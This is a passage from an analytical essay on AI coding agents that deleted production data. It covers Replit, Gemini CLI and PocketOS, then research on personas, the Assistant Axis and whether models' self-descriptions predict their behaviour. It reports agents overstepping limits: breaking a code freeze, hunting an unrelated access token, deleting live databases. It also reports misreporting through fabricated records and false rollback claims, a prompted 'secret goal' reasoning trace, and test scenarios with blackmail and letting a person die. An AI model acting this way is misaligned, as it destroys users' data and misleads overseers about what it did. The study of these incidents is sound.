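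The agent's account of the timing also differs from Lemkin's. The agent wrote that Lemkin had "immediately" told it to stop, which implies he was present when the command ran. According to Lemkin's own post, the data disappeared between sessions. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company report that likewise describes him returning to the project and finding the records gone.

All of this would fit a sequence in which something emptied the database earlier, the agent ran `db:push` in front of Lemkin while trying to deal with the loss, and it then blamed that command when he accused it. The agent could still be responsible, since one of its earlier commands may have emptied the database, and Masad presumably had logs to consult. But its confession may name the wrong command. Lemkin's screenshots don't provide the timestamped list of commands that would settle this.

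### Whether the agent covered anything up

The agent's false statement was a cover-up only if the agent had access to the truth and made the statement because doing so kept the truth from Lemkin.

Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and fake reports before he found the database empty, and he said then that they hid bugs. These dates don't support the several accounts that treat the invented data as a cover-up of the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports Lemkin as saying that the agent tried to hide the incident by fabricating reports and user data, and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says something similar in its AI-generated summary. The Register lists the most striking fabrication, a database of 4,000 fictional people, among the agent's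 "other errors" and does not connect it with the deletion.

Lemkin also said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something, but accounts differ on what. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company's account, links the warnings to code changes during the freeze, as does a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Register places the remark right after the fictional people, which suggests the warnings were about made-up data. He does not specifically warn the agent against deleting the database in any of these accounts.

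The fake data is more likely to have been an attempt to conceal bugs, but it too may have a simpler explanation. An agent whose training rewarded programs that run and pass their checks may fill a gap with made-up records simply because the page then displays something. The user is misled either way. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the agent an equally easy way to pass the check with records plainly labelled as samples, and seeing whether it still left the label off.

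The false statement about rollback is an even worse fit, since somebody hiding the damage would hardly announce that it was total and permanent. The statement was also part of the confession, in which the agent claimed to have destroyed all the database versions when it had not. So the part of its self-accusation that Lemkin could test was false and overstated its guilt. The 95 out of 100 also deserves little weight, because an agent that considered the data lost could hardly have allowed for its recovery.

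Masad's explanation, that the agent lacked the documents, accounts for the error without assuming a motive. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* says that Replit's quick-start guide told users that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin could have looked this up, but he seems at first to have believed the agent. SaaStr says that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and an agent can do that much harm without intending to deceive anyone.

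In its first message, the agent wrote that "something" had cleared the data. The published messages do not show whether the model's input at that point included a command that had deleted the records. If it did, the message was evasive at best, but if the agent had started without that history and found the tables empty, it was a fair report.

### What "panicked" could mean

Lemkin's question mentioned a deletion, a lack of permission and a freeze. The agent's reply repeated all three and added that it had panicked. People who wreck a system with a rash command often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing has learned this. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology because they echo the kinds of things humans say. A model asked to explain a disastrous command would quite probably write "I panicked" whether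 or not anything like panic had occurred, so the phrase is almost no evidence either way.

The claim of panic could still be tested if "panic" means that the agent, after an alarming result, acts hastily and skips checks it would otherwise make. Replit could have restored the project to the moment before the command, run the agent fifty times with empty query results and fifty times with normal ones, and counted how often it broke the freeze in each case. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could also have searched it for a pattern that works like panic.

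The breach on 20 July is a rough substitute for the first of these tests. It happened at the start of an ordinary working day, after the database had been restored, and none of the accounts mentions an alarming result before it. SaaStr also describes unauthorised changes during freezes as a recurring problem. If the agent tended to make changes despite freezes, panic isn't needed to explain why it did so on Day 9. Panic might still explain why it chose that command, but so would misreading "No changes detected" to mean that the command was harmless.

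SaaStr's account shows how easily the word "panicked" can come to be treated as a cause. According to the account, the agent ran destructive commands when it "panicked" after seeing empty query results. The word is in quotation marks, but there is no other reason in the sentence, and the only source for this one appears to be the agent.

The way Lemkin spoke to the agent may have shaped what it wrote. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke infers from the posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. Goedecke argues that this backfires, because a conversation full of blunders and grovelling makes further blunders more likely. If he is right, the apology email of Day 8 may have contributed to later mistakes. But Goedecke reports no experiment, and nobody outside Replit can say how much of the Day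 8 conversation was still in the model's input on Day 9. His argument explains the agent's words better than it explains the missing data.

The lack of safeguards explains how a bad command could reach live data, but not why the agent ran any command after being told to change nothing. SaaStr calls the shared database the "biggest issue" and admits it had never occurred to the team that development and live data would be stored together. With two databases, even the worst command the agent could have run would have deleted only Lemkin's test records.

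The agent, which often ignored the freeze, probably misjudged a database command and ran it on data it should never have been able to reach. When its user accused it, it seems to have written the sort of apology a mortified employee would write.

### Gemini CLI and the files sent "to an unknown location"

A few days later, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted a user's files and gave an even more abject apology. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, had asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder, which he then could not find. The agent searched for the files several times without success, then wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and referred to its "gross incompetence", Slashdot reports.

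Nothing in that account suggests that Gupta had bullied the agent. He had told it that something was missing, and it reproached itself after its searches failed. Agents can therefore produce this kind of language without an angry user, which is evidence against blaming Lemkin's questions for all of the Replit agent's self-reproach. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that Gupta's post has since disappeared, which makes his exact messages harder to check.

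The agent also offered an explanation in its apology, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage. It wrote that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the later move commands as successful, and that these had sent the files "to an unknown location".

The beginning of this agrees with the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, but the end does not. If the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's intended name. Each later move then does the same with another file, overwriting the previous one. Only the last file survived, as Gupta himself worked out, so a user who believed the apology would have searched for files that no longer existed.

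The agent introduced its explanation as a "review of the commands", so it was reading the record, as Gupta did, though Gupta read it better. The Hacker News users disagreed about whether this makes it worth asking the model "why did you do that?" One called the question pointless, because the model can only play the part of a person answering. Another replied that the model can at least reread a very long transcript faster than its user can, and that some tools don't show the user the whole transcript. On this view the answer is a quick first guess about what went wrong, and the user can decide whether to look into it further.

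A third user proposed giving the model a false history in which it takes an action it never took, then asking it why. He expected it to invent a reason readily. If it does, an equally fluent explanation of a real action is not good evidence of that action's cause. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on such after-the-fact explanations.

### PocketOS and the agent that "confessed in writing"

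Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not operate Cursor.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the live system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that, it needed an access token (a string of characters that works like a password), which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did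 not realise that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He prints the same command and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but deletions sent straight to its programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume around 13 April, and a Railway employee gave the same explanation in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

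Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and wrote, "that's exactly what I did". It listed what it had failed to check and said it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane made this reply the centre of his post and called it "the agent on the record, in writing".

Most of what the agent wrote was already on record. Crane had the command, knew that nobody had asked for a deletion, and could read the rules himself. The only new claim was that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent meant to delete a test volume and the loss of the live data was an accident, much as the destruction of Alice's car was a side effect of Bob's fire. The claim is plausible because the agent was working in staging, but for the same reason, a model that had made no such assumption could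 easily have come up with it afterwards. Text that the agent wrote before sending the request might show whether it had made the assumption at the time, but Crane quotes none.

In other respects the confession went too far. The rule it quoted at greatest length forbids destructive *git* commands, git being the standard system for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, and the agent brought it under the rule only by arguing that it was "far worse". The agent also called the deletion irreversible, and Crane's backups seemed to have gone with the volume, but Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The agent had better grounds for calling the deletion irreversible than Replit's agent had for its similar mistake, because Railway's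 documentation described such deletions as permanent.

As Crane quotes it, the confession also contains nothing about the token. Yet the search for the token is the best evidence in the episode that a goal was guiding what the agent did. The agent lacked the access its plan required, so it went through files unrelated to its task until it found some. Better checking might prevent another mistaken command, but an agent that hunts for credentials when it meets an obstacle may do so again on quite different tasks. Crane and Railway used the files and the request to establish how the agent got access, which a reader who relied on the agent's list of its own failings would have missed.

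The remedies did not depend on the confession either, since they would help whether the agent had guessed, misread something or acted out of spite. Railway extended its 48-hour undo to deletions sent through the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, and backups stored elsewhere.

### Explanations with and without a log

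An agent's explanation can be perfectly good when there is something to check it against. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted most of the data on a user's Mac. The user showed Claude the log, and it identified the command responsible, an instruction to delete three project folders and `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm this. Claude referred to "the Claude Code instance" in the third person, but this did not make its explanation any less accurate. Claude also said the instance had included the home directory "accidentally", which was the only part of the explanation that readers could not confirm from the command.

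Without such a record, an agent may make up an explanation. In the forum thread *Source file deletion*, a Cursor user reported that three files had vanished after he saved them to version control. When asked what had happened, the agent suggested that an old operation had resumed or that something had gone wrong with symlinks, which are files that point to other files. The user replied that none of the three files had any symlinks. Psychologists call a sincere-sounding but false explanation of this kind *confabulation*. The agent did qualify its symlink explanation with an "if", so it was more cautious than the Replit agent had been about rollback.

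Other deletions have made the news without a memorable confession from the agent. In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped most of the files on one Mac and, days later, a software engineer's production database. Readers quoted by Slashdot (2026) scoffed at an assurance that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but neither they nor the assurance gave a count of sessions that ended safely. Ferreira, in *Claude Code deletes developer's production setup, including its database and snapshots*, attributes another loss, without reference to the agent's mood, to permissions that were too broad and an agent that lacked the context to understand what a second website was for.

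The tone of the apologies varies far more than the damage does. AINauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's profile folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo its error. It apologized with "Sorry, typo", which described the mix-up poorly, just as "panicked" was a poor description of whatever happened at Replit. Ranking these incidents by the remorse in the apology would put the loss of the profile folder at the bottom and the loss of Lemkin's database, which came back the next day, close to the top.

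## The theory that a character is speaking

One theory holds that a language model writes lines for characters, and that the "I" in "I panicked" is whichever character it is writing at the time. On this view, Replit's agent was writing a mortified employee when it apologised, and Kosinski's GPT-4 was writing a prisoner when it planned its escape. The theory originally described models that had only been through pre-training, and researchers later extended it to finished chatbots.

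### From simulators to role-play

*Simulators*, an essay that a writer known as janus posted online in September 2022, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people but don't share their goals. janus calls the trained network a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. The network can write a detective and a murderer in the same story, and would write a character with the opposite goals just as readily, so there is little reason to think it shares any character's goals.

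Some heavy users thought of the network as an actor that cares only about playing its roles well, but janus objected that such an actor would have plans of its own. It would try to make text easier to predict, and it would resist being shut down because it could predict nothing afterwards. Pre-training does not reward such plans, because it scores the network on predicting text that people have already written, not on the consequences of text it generates.

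This argument applies only to pre-training. In post-training, people rate the model's own replies, so a goal about the effects of its text could in principle form then.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots, including Bing's. A chatbot's input begins with hidden text that describes an assistant, and the model continues as such an assistant would. The conversation then adds to this description or overrides it, so a user can lead the model to play a different character without meaning to. Novels and films supply many familiar characters, such as the rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself.

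Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The person answering normally thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have chosen one, because it only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, Sydney may not yet have had a particular secret when it asked Roose whether it could tell him one.

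Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to distinguish kinds of false statements. A model that is making something up will give widely varying answers, while one that has learned a wrong fact will keep repeating it. A model playing a deceiver may be just as consistent with any one listener, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows, as a crooked car dealer lies about the mileage only to buyers who can't check it. Replit could have tested its agent's claim that a rollback was impossible by first regenerating the reply and then repeating the exchange with a user who plainly knew how rollbacks worked.

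Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no authentic voice underneath and is "role-play all the way down". But they were mainly discussing models without post-training, and they concede that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down in post-trained models.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the theory to those models. Their *persona selection model* has two parts:

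1. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. It needs them because predicting what somebody will write next takes some model of what that person believes and wants.
2. Post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines its traits. Users then mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

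A strict version treats post-training as an application of Bayes' rule. If developers train the model to give reply y to message x, the probability of each possible character c changes like this:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Training a model on a response makes characters who would probably have written it more likely, along with their other traits. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin's replies in German. Marks and colleagues think the strict version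 of the theory is somewhat too strong, because post-training also seems to create things that were not there before.

Other evidence for this theory comes from chatbots' false statements about themselves. A Claude model running a vending-machine business offered to deliver a customer's purchases in person, and described its outfit as "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A developer would have no obvious reason to train a chatbot to say it wears a blazer, but most of the people in the training text have bodies and clothes, and a character built from them will sometimes have these too.

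The paperclip case looks more sinister. Many models write a *reasoning trace*, which is text that works towards an answer before giving it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its reasoning trace for it with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the subject up, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

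An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have produced this goal. The half-sentence already stated that there was a secret goal, so the model only had to name one, and it named the most famous. A model with no secret goal would also have had to finish the sentence, and a model with a real one might well have named paperclips anyway. The completion is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether the model has a hidden goal. It does show that the model could write a scheming AI as a character, and that a reasoning trace can be as much a performance as any other text.

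The theory's weakness is that it explains a great deal after the fact. The persona accounts for a chatbot behaving like a person, but the theory can also explain mistakes that few competent people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is then trying to write a knowledgeable assistant and failing, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist give the wrong figure. They may well be right, but the theory needs independent evidence because it fits both kinds of behaviour.

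### How researchers found the Assistant inside three models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this support in the internal activity of three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, with five instructions for each. Combining each instruction with the same 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role.

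As a model writes a token, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged these lists over the replies in which the model had really taken on the part. They then calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. When they measured the model's activity as its ordinary self along this direction, it fell almost at the consultants' extreme. They had calculated the direction from the roles alone, so the method did not guarantee this result.

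The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activity when it responds as itself minus its average activity across the roles it fully played. A reply's position along this axis measures how Assistant-like the model is while writing it.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that built it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. When it was steered further, it produced something more like an oracle's speech and said "That's the only way you'll be free", though nobody had asked about freedom. This is a single published sample, but strong steering often produced such theatrical, mystical prose.

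Lu and colleagues also used the axis to steer two models that had not been through post-training. When steered towards the Assistant and asked to complete "My job is to", the models wrote more often about work such as therapy and consulting, and less often about a religious purpose. This supports the idea of selection, because it suggests that post-training built the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the model could already write.

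Lu and colleagues then studied *persona drift*, in which a model moves away from the Assistant during a conversation. They had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant. Philosophical discussions of AI and therapy-like conversations, in which the user worked through emotional problems, moved them well away from it. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

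One message that caused drift accused the model of "still performing" a routine about the constraints of its training. Roose put similar pressure on Bing's model by asking it to be as unfiltered as possible, though nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could have measured the effect.

The latest message mattered most, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This would fit how easily Roose's question about rakes turned Sydney back into a shopping assistant. It also suggests that a limit on conversation length works partly by leaving users less time to reach the kind of message that causes drift.

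Anthropic describes a simulated conversation in which Llama gradually became the romantic companion of a distressed user, then encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm. When the researchers repeated the conversation with the same user messages but held the model's activity near the Assistant, it no longer did so. They used this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at a layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is below τ, the rule adds enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Applying the rule reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to elicit them, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. The position on the axis therefore helps to cause the behaviour.

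Distance from the Assistant doesn't identify which character is speaking. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Their three models are much weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026, which may be tethered more tightly.

### Whether a character's words say anything about the system

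The theory suggests a quick way to dismiss any alarming transcript:

1. The words fit a character, such as a trapped AI.
2. The prompt evoked that character.
3. So the words say nothing about the system.

The premises are true of Kosinski's thread, since he had assigned the chatbot its role, and nearly as true of Sydney's shadow-self speech. They fit other cases less well. Roose did nothing as direct to make Sydney act like a lover, and nothing in Marks and colleagues' account suggests that the vending-machine customer had asked the chatbot to play a man in a blazer.

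Even where both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also assumes that the choice of character makes no difference to what the system does. That assumption is false. Lu and colleagues asked their three models harmful questions with and without instructions to play a role likely to comply. Depending on the model, the rate of harmful answers was 0.5% to 4.5% without the role and 65.3% to 88.5% with it. The role changed what information the models gave as well as how they described themselves.

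If the model has tools, the text it writes for a character can include commands. Kosinski's GPT-4 tried to run a search that fit the character it was playing. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that persuades a user to send real money to a bank account. The user would lose the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

A character's behaviour can also change when it expresses emotion. Marks and colleagues cite a report by Google's Gemini team that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. We would expect this if the model was writing a panicking player, because such a player makes bad moves as well as saying that they are panicking. If an agent wrote "I'm panicking" during a task, its user would therefore have a reason to check the next command. Replit's agent, however, mentioned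 panic only after Lemkin had accused it.

So a first-person statement can be evidence about which character is active, and therefore about what the system will do next. The longer the character lasts, the more of the system's behavior the statement can help predict. Kosinski's prisoner lasted only for one conversation and the new instance that received the same role through the code. The next user of GPT-4 can learn almost nothing from the prisoner's statements, except that the same prompt might bring the character back.

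The Assistant is different because training has built it into the model's weights and it appears by default in every new conversation. The model may be only loosely tethered to the Assistant, as Lu and colleagues describe, but it stayed in that character throughout the coding conversations. The Assistant's traits are therefore dispositions of the product. If a chatbot kept writing that it wanted to be free while helping people with spreadsheets, and none of them had raised the subject, it would not be reassuring to hear that this was only a character. Post-training would have selected a character who wants to be free, and such characters often try to escape in the stories the model learned from.

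That would be a reason to test the chatbot, but not proof of how it would act. The Claude model with the blazer was apparently speaking as the Assistant too, and it was wrong about having a body. Characters can be just as wrong about their own courage or honesty, and a model trained on many novels will have been trained on many examples of this.

### Whether anything other than the character has goals

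All of this assumes that the character's traits explain what the system does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of its behavior the traits explain, and they describe several views.

On the *masked shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the language model has goals of its own, which may be alien. It plays the Assistant as a mask only because this serves those goals. "I want to be free" is then a line spoken by the mask. A model skilled at scheming would keep its goals out of such lines, so neither speeches like Sydney's nor cheerful claims of contentment reveal much about them. Shanahan and colleagues argue that outbursts like Sydney's show only that the model can play disagreeable characters, rather than revealing its real nature.

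On the opposing *operating system* view, the language model is like a simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no more goals than the laws of physics do. Sydney's wish for freedom, expressed for one evening, would then belong to a character that disappeared when the conversation ended. But if the Assistant consistently expressed such a wish and acted on it, it would make sense to treat the wish as the system's own, because the engine behind the character would have no goals of its own.

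Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism, a *router*, that chooses between characters. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored and to stay with any character that holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. Such a router might favor a lovesick character, though there is no evidence that Bing had a router.

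A router could deceive people without any character telling a lie. In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a character who knows what happened and lies about it, or it could learn to hand such questions to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully says they don't know. Questioning the second character about their motives would not reveal the deception, even if they were honest and self-aware.

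The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem as though it were part of a programming file. This counts against a strong shoggoth, since we might expect a model with its own agenda to pursue it outside chats too. A coin-toss experiment counts against the idea that a finished chatbot is purely a predictor of text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the model's favourite kinds of task, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result of the toss and had the model continue it.

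The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 variants, including those where tails led to the preferred task. The version of the model that had only been pre-trained gave each result a probability of about 50%. The model was completing the user's line, so the Assistant's preference had affected text outside the Assistant's own lines.

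This result would be explained by a shoggoth with the same preferences, an operating system in which the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or a model that has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. Under any of these explanations, the experiment detected a preference without relying on the model to describe one.

Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity that exist only after post-training. They made up under 1% of the patterns in one study, but they often relate to things only chatbots do, such as answering questions about the model's emotions. Some of what a chatbot writes about its feelings may therefore depend on something post-training added, not just on characters from the training text.

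Marks and colleagues offer a reason to expect most goals to belong to characters. A model can already simulate people with goals, and adapting one of them to meet developers' requirements is easier than developing a new kind of goal from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb. But they point out that programs have learned superhuman chess by trial and error, without human examples and so without characters to adapt. More post-training creates more opportunity for goals that belong to no character to form. They did not find that their theory predicted chatbots' behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful.

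### Ascribing desires by what they explain

Some philosophers would say that a system can have desires whether or not there is anything behind the character it plays. According to *interpretationism*, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that even very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't require consciousness. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that if this view is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises arguments against attributing minds to language models, urges more caution about consciousness than about beliefs and desires.

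In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look at a system's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

Under interpretationism, a chatbot's statement that it wants something isn't enough to establish that it does. A desire for freedom would explain one of Sydney's speeches but very little else that it did. It wouldn't explain why Sydney had earlier declined to change its rules, or why it used its web access to look up rakes. By contrast, a desire to fix the mismatched credential explains much of what the PocketOS agent did, including its search through unrelated files for a token. An interpretationist therefore has a better case for ascribing a desire to that agent than to Sydney, even though Sydney was the one that talked about its longings.

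Defenders of the role-play account can reply that "it is playing someone who wants this" explains the same behaviour as "it wants this". The two hypotheses differ on what should happen when a new prompt brings in a new character. The goal should disappear if it belonged to the old character, but persist if it belonged to the underlying model. An interpretationist could accept this and ascribe desires to each conversation separately. Then Kosinski's GPT-4 may, for about half an hour, have wanted to get out, but that would be no reason to expect the same of any other conversation.

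Dung and Thormann (2026) use the name "inflationists" for people who think that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's "I want to be free" reports nothing, true or false. But their claim is about meaning, and it leaves open what the system will do.

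Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise attempts to settle the question by looking inside the model in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They think matching patterns of activity to words like "belief" and "desire" is too fragile, and want such research grounded in behaviour. This is a strong objection to finding a pattern, labelling it "wants freedom" and stopping there, but it applies less to the work on the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues changed the activity and then checked what the models did.

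## Experiments comparing models' self-descriptions with their behaviour

Even if the "I" in a chatbot's reply refers to a character, that character may still describe the system accurately. The simplest test is to measure how often a model does something, ask it how often it does it, and compare the two figures. But a match would not prove much by itself. A chatbot that says it sometimes gives in to insistent users will usually be right, because most chatbots do, and someone who had never used it could have guessed the same.

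In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar used two controls to test whether a model's self-descriptions reflect information specific to that model. They asked the model each question twice, once about itself and once about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked whether other models' answers predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. If the self-descriptions do reflect such information, the model's answers about itself should predict its behaviour best.

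### How to score a self-description

One of their tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers multiple-choice exam questions, 20 from each of 57 subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that another option is right and asks it to reconsider. The researchers record the share of correct answers the model then abandons in each subject. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

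They score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here pᵢ is the predicted rate in situation i, yᵢ is the measured rate, and p̄ and ȳ are their averages. The value of r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the model predicts it will give in most where it gives in least. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in measured rates that the predictions account for, so an r of 0.24 corresponds to about 6%.

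The correlation doesn't show whether a model's predicted rates are too high or too low overall. A model that predicted rates of 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates were 30%, 60% and 90% would have a correlation of 1, so Blandfort and Pawar measured overstatement and understatement separately.

Asked how often it would give in to a user's objections, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. Because the prediction never varied, it couldn't show which subjects were riskier, and no correlation with Llama's behaviour could be calculated. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and objections, its predictions correlated with its measured rates at r = 0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates was a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, at r = 0.37.

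### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The full study used nine such tests. Besides sycophancy, they covered exam accuracy, demographic bias, picking wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, and using a forbidden tool under pressure. Two tests had the model act as an airline's agent while a customer demanded something against the rules. The last placed it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each entered twice, with and without a reasoning trace.

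| Who predicts, and about whom | What the predictor sees | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
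| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody; the average of other models' behaviour | Nothing | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Other models' answers matched better, by more than chance would explain, probably in part because averaging several predictions cancels out some errors. A comparison without averaging gave similar results, with a model's answers matching its own behaviour at 0.27 and another model's behaviour at 0.25.

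A lack of differences between models could largely explain poor self-prediction on exam accuracy, but not on the test of whether the airline's agent breaks the rules. Models find the same exam subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model, compared with about 97% on the airline test. Other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's behaviour on the airline test (r = −0.09), so a model that knew its own tendencies could have made better predictions. But models' predictions about themselves reached an r of only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the exact items.

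That result needs some caution because it rests on only seven situations per model and because, in agentic tasks, the "exact items" cover only the start of a long interaction. A model may fail to predict the outcome because it cannot foresee what the customer will say on the tenth turn. A person who knew their own temper well might fail for the same reason. The finding is firmer for the five tests in which the model saw the whole situation.

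Models did consistently make more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. They predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves on the six tests where a high rate is harmful, and 7 points higher for exam accuracy.

The wording of the replies suggests why. When asked what it would do, a model tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict a rate of 0%. When asked about AI assistants in general, the same model estimated a frequency, reasoning in one case that a typical assistant "will heavily weight the user's confidence". Describing the misconduct more explicitly made the denials stronger. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average, but 0% when the description stated that the test measured this behaviour. In the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and a preventable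 death, models almost always predicted 0%, even when shown the whole scenario. Measured rates in the preventable-death scenario were as high as 85%.

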